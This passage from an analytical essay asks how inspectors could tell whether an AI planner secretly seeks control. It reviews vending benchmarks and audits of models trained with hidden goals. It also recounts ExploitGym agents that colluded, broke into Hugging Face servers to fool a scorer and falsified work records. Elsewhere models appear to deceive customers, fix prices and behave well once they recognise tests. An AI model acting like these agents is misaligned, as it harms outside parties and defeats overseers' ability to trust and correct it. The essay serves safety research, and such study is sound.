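A business test is closer to the buildout because the agent has to spend money. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is easy, but performance often deteriorates over long runs. In one run, a model mistakenly treated the business as closed and tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. *Vending-Bench* also notes that the abilities to acquire capital and manage resources have dual-use potential.

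In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic worked with the startup Andon Labs to let its Claude model run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, a heavy novelty, Claude began stocking metal items and selling them below cost. It also gave discounts and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. The shop lost money over the month. That December, Anthropic said newer models and better tools had mostly ended the losses.

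An inspector who saw only the shop's inventory would have found dense metal that customers wouldn't buy at full price. This small case of unexplained demand arose because the AI shopkeeper was too accommodating.

One could also make the opposite mistake and see greed in an AI that was told to make money. *Vending-Bench 2* tells the agent to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance over a simulated year. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than earlier models, partly by promising a customer a refund it never paid and by fixing prices with competing agents.

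Later tests cover online shops and a supermarket. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents in this kind of simulation are judged by their accumulated balance. *AutoVend* (2026) adds that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed, and that some newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions. An inspector would need a record of those actions, because two agents could each lose $10,000, one by buying tungsten cubes and the other by buying computers that it controlled.

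An AI that wants control should make mistakes that mostly give it more control, rather than the varied mistakes expected from poor judgment. Suppose an AI planner made 40 costly mistakes, each of which either increased or reduced people's role in the plant. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the chance that 30 or more mistakes reduced people's role would be about 1 in 900. But an innocent planner could make the same one-sided mistakes if it had learned to expect too much of robots from years of enthusiastic writing about them.

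As with a company that keeps its loss-making robots, the evidence would be stronger if the planner persisted after managers had shown it the losses. Even this evidence would be imperfect, because Claude also repeated mistakes in the shop. When an employee pointed out that staff discounts made little sense because nearly all its customers were staff, Claude agreed and announced that it would end them, but it was offering them again within days.

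### Looking for a planted goal

Researchers can also plant a goal in a model and see whether auditors find it, as Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers during training, even when this meant adopting odd habits that users wouldn't want, and then trained it to keep this goal secret. Four teams that were not told the goal investigated the model. Three could examine its internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only chat with the model, and failed. The training data gave the successful teams some inside knowledge, much as defectors gave the West inside knowledge of Biopreparat.

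Human auditors can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI auditors that can play it repeatedly. An AI investigator found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses, so the researchers pooled the findings of many investigators, which raised the rate to 42 percent. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and methods for reading the model's internal activity. Anthropic had used this game to develop the investigator, so these rates may overstate its ability.

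A much larger test gave less encouraging results for reading a model's internals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors and avoid confessing it. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator studied each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with conversation alone and 58 percent with the best tool, which used another AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue. Tools that read internal activity did worse than the best tool, and one of them led the investigator to pursue problems that the model did not have.

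| Auditor | What it studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams with internals and training data | One model with a secret goal | All found it |
| One human team with conversation only | The same model | Did not find it |
| AI investigator with internals and training data | The same model | Found it in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many investigators pooled findings |
| AI investigator with conversation only | 56 models with hidden behaviors | Found the behavior in 35.5% of attempts |
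| The same investigator with the best tool | The same 56 models | 58% |
| Human working with an AI auditor | Three saboteurs and two harmless models | Caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model |

The last row comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release checks would catch a model that was trying to sabotage the company. The result is reassuring only about careless saboteurs, because the researchers had not trained these models to hide what they were doing. It is also weak evidence about false alarms, because auditors who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both harmless models in this test a quarter of the time.

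Sheshadri and colleagues give no false alarm rate for innocent models, because every model they tested had something to find. Someone inspecting a real planning AI would not know whether it had a hidden goal. Their test also counted an investigation as a success if only one guess in ten was correct, and a regulator could hardly act on a list with nine wrong accusations. The difficulty depends heavily on how a model was trained. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51 percent of the time with the easiest group of models but only 22 percent with the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real misaligned AI would resemble.

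It is still unclear how much inspectors would gain from reading a model's internals. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that agents with tools for reading internals predicted a model's behavior no better than agents that only read the transcript. The three successful teams in the Marks experiment had access to both internals and training data, so their success does not show which mattered more. Training data might be more valuable, especially if an AI's goal came from something identifiable in its training.

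Outsiders who see only the finished construction plans have less information than any of these auditors, since even the human team that failed could question the model freely. A regulator would need to question the planner at length, and preferably see its training records too, to have a reasonable chance of discovering the planner's goal.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, investigators had to work out the motives of AI agents that nobody had deliberately trained to have a secret goal. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into practice software by a particular route. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its servers,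 some private databases and private code.

Some agents directed others, and hundreds dropped other work to join in. This would have looked to Hugging Face like a coordinated seizure of resources. Yet METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into by the required route. The agents had worked out how to produce a passing answer anyway, but believed the scorer would check the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They hoped data at Hugging Face would help them fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answer they already had.

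An observer who knew how the scorer worked, but not what the agents mistakenly believed, would therefore have seen no reason for the attack. A factory inspector could make the same mistake by ruling out a motive because no well-informed planner would have acted on it.

The investigators learned about these beliefs from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. The agents' behavior offered some further evidence of the beliefs. One agent that had organized much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's servers were connected to the test's machines. It sent other agents to check, and after they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted the servers for their own sake would have had reason to continue. But this agent's record ends soon afterwards, and it may have run out of its computing budget.

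Wanting to pass the test does not explain all of the agents' behavior. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but give the others useful information. METR reports that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined partly out of a general inclination to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, includes the reasoning of an agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to participate.

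The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more text than they could read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. About 5 percent of the attackers were running the same model. The AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, so the investigators' findings may be too charitable. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries that the attackers had inserted, though all the ones the investigators found were small experiments. The investigators could not question the internal OpenAI model that carried out most of the attack.

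OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, which did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One commenter on LessWrong criticized OpenAI for these restrictions and wanted outside investigators to be as independent as those who examine plane crashes. The omissions matter a great deal for judging motive, because a goal that appeared in many unrelated situations would be much more worrying than one that a faulty test provoked.

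People disagree about whether the agents had "gone rogue". In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, says the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do in a badly secured test. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk, calls the attack negligence. Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls it a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one people get.

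Misra may be right about the cause, but OpenAI did not want its agents to break into another company and would have rejected the plan, so the agents fit the narrow definition of misaligned AI. Nothing in the published findings suggests that they were preparing a takeover. Training could still produce an AI that makes dangerous plans without seeking a takeover, much as the AI systems in Christiano's story learned to fake good results.

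The rest of the dispute is about how far such agents could get. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risk, told Gulf News that an AI could rent or steal computers elsewhere, where its developer couldn't switch it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks this is unrealistic for now because the best models need massive data centers and very few places could host them. That protection will gradually weaken as more data centers are built, whether people or an AI direct the construction.

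The agents were also easier to investigate than a careful deceiver would be. They tried to falsify records of their actions but seemed unconcerned that somebody might read their reasoning. An AI that expected inspectors to read its reasoning might not write down its motives.

### Making profit and control diverge

None of these studies tested an AI directing real industrial construction. Their agents operated computers, ran shops and carried out cyberattacks. The most direct experiment would ask an AI to design industrial plants in a setting where the most profitable plan differs from the plan that leaves people with the least control.

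A test could ask an AI to choose between two plans for a packaging plant. In one, a human night shift can stop the machines. In the other, the plant runs without people and costs $1 million a year more. Researchers would vary the extra cost to find out how much of the company's money the AI would spend to remove the night shift. They would also need a version in which another company's software, not the AI, would run the robots. An AI that only overrates robots should overspend in both versions, while one that wants control for itself has more reason to overspend when it would run the robots. This follows the method of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, who checked whether models still took a shortcut once it had stopped being useful.

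Results from these experiments could be much stronger evidence than any building feature an inspector might look for. Suppose an honest planner recommends the more expensive plan 5 percent of the time, by mistake, and a steering planner recommends it 15 percent of the time. If a planner recommended it in 15 of 100 trials, that result would be about 1,100 times as likely from a steering planner as from an honest one. With an initial estimate of 1 percent, the probability that the planner was steering would rise to 92 percent.

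But a planner that recognized the test could behave honestly until it was over. If a steering planner recognized 90 percent of the trials as tests, it would recommend the expensive plan only about 6 percent of the time.

| | Steering planner that never notices the test | Steering planner that notices 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive plans in 100 trials | 15 | 6 |
| Likelihood ratio, if an honest planner averages 5 | about 1,100 | about 1.1 |
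| Estimate that it is steering, starting from 1% | 92% | 1.1% |

Researchers could run more trials, since each one costs little. If the true rate is 6 percent, it would take about 4,600 trials on average to raise the estimate to even odds. But they would also need to know that an honest planner's rate is 5 percent rather than 6, and nobody has a known honest planner to measure.

Models sometimes recognize tests, and some newer ones do so more often. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in about 13 percent of the transcripts from one automated audit, more often than earlier models had, and that it tended to behave unusually well after saying so. *Instrumental Choices* used office tasks designed to look realistic, and only 11 of its 1,680 transcripts clearly mentioned a test. In ten of those, the model did not take the shortcut. The researchers could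 not tell how often a model recognized a test without mentioning it.

A test made from a company's real work would be harder to recognize. The company could take a request that its planner had already handled, change only the price of the robots, and submit it again. Karvonen and colleagues similarly explain surprising answers from language models by editing the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. The company could also test the planner on a live request by quoting too high a price and correcting it before anyone signed the order. The planner might notice the altered price if it could look up the supplier's price list, and a planner with enough influence to steer construction usually could.
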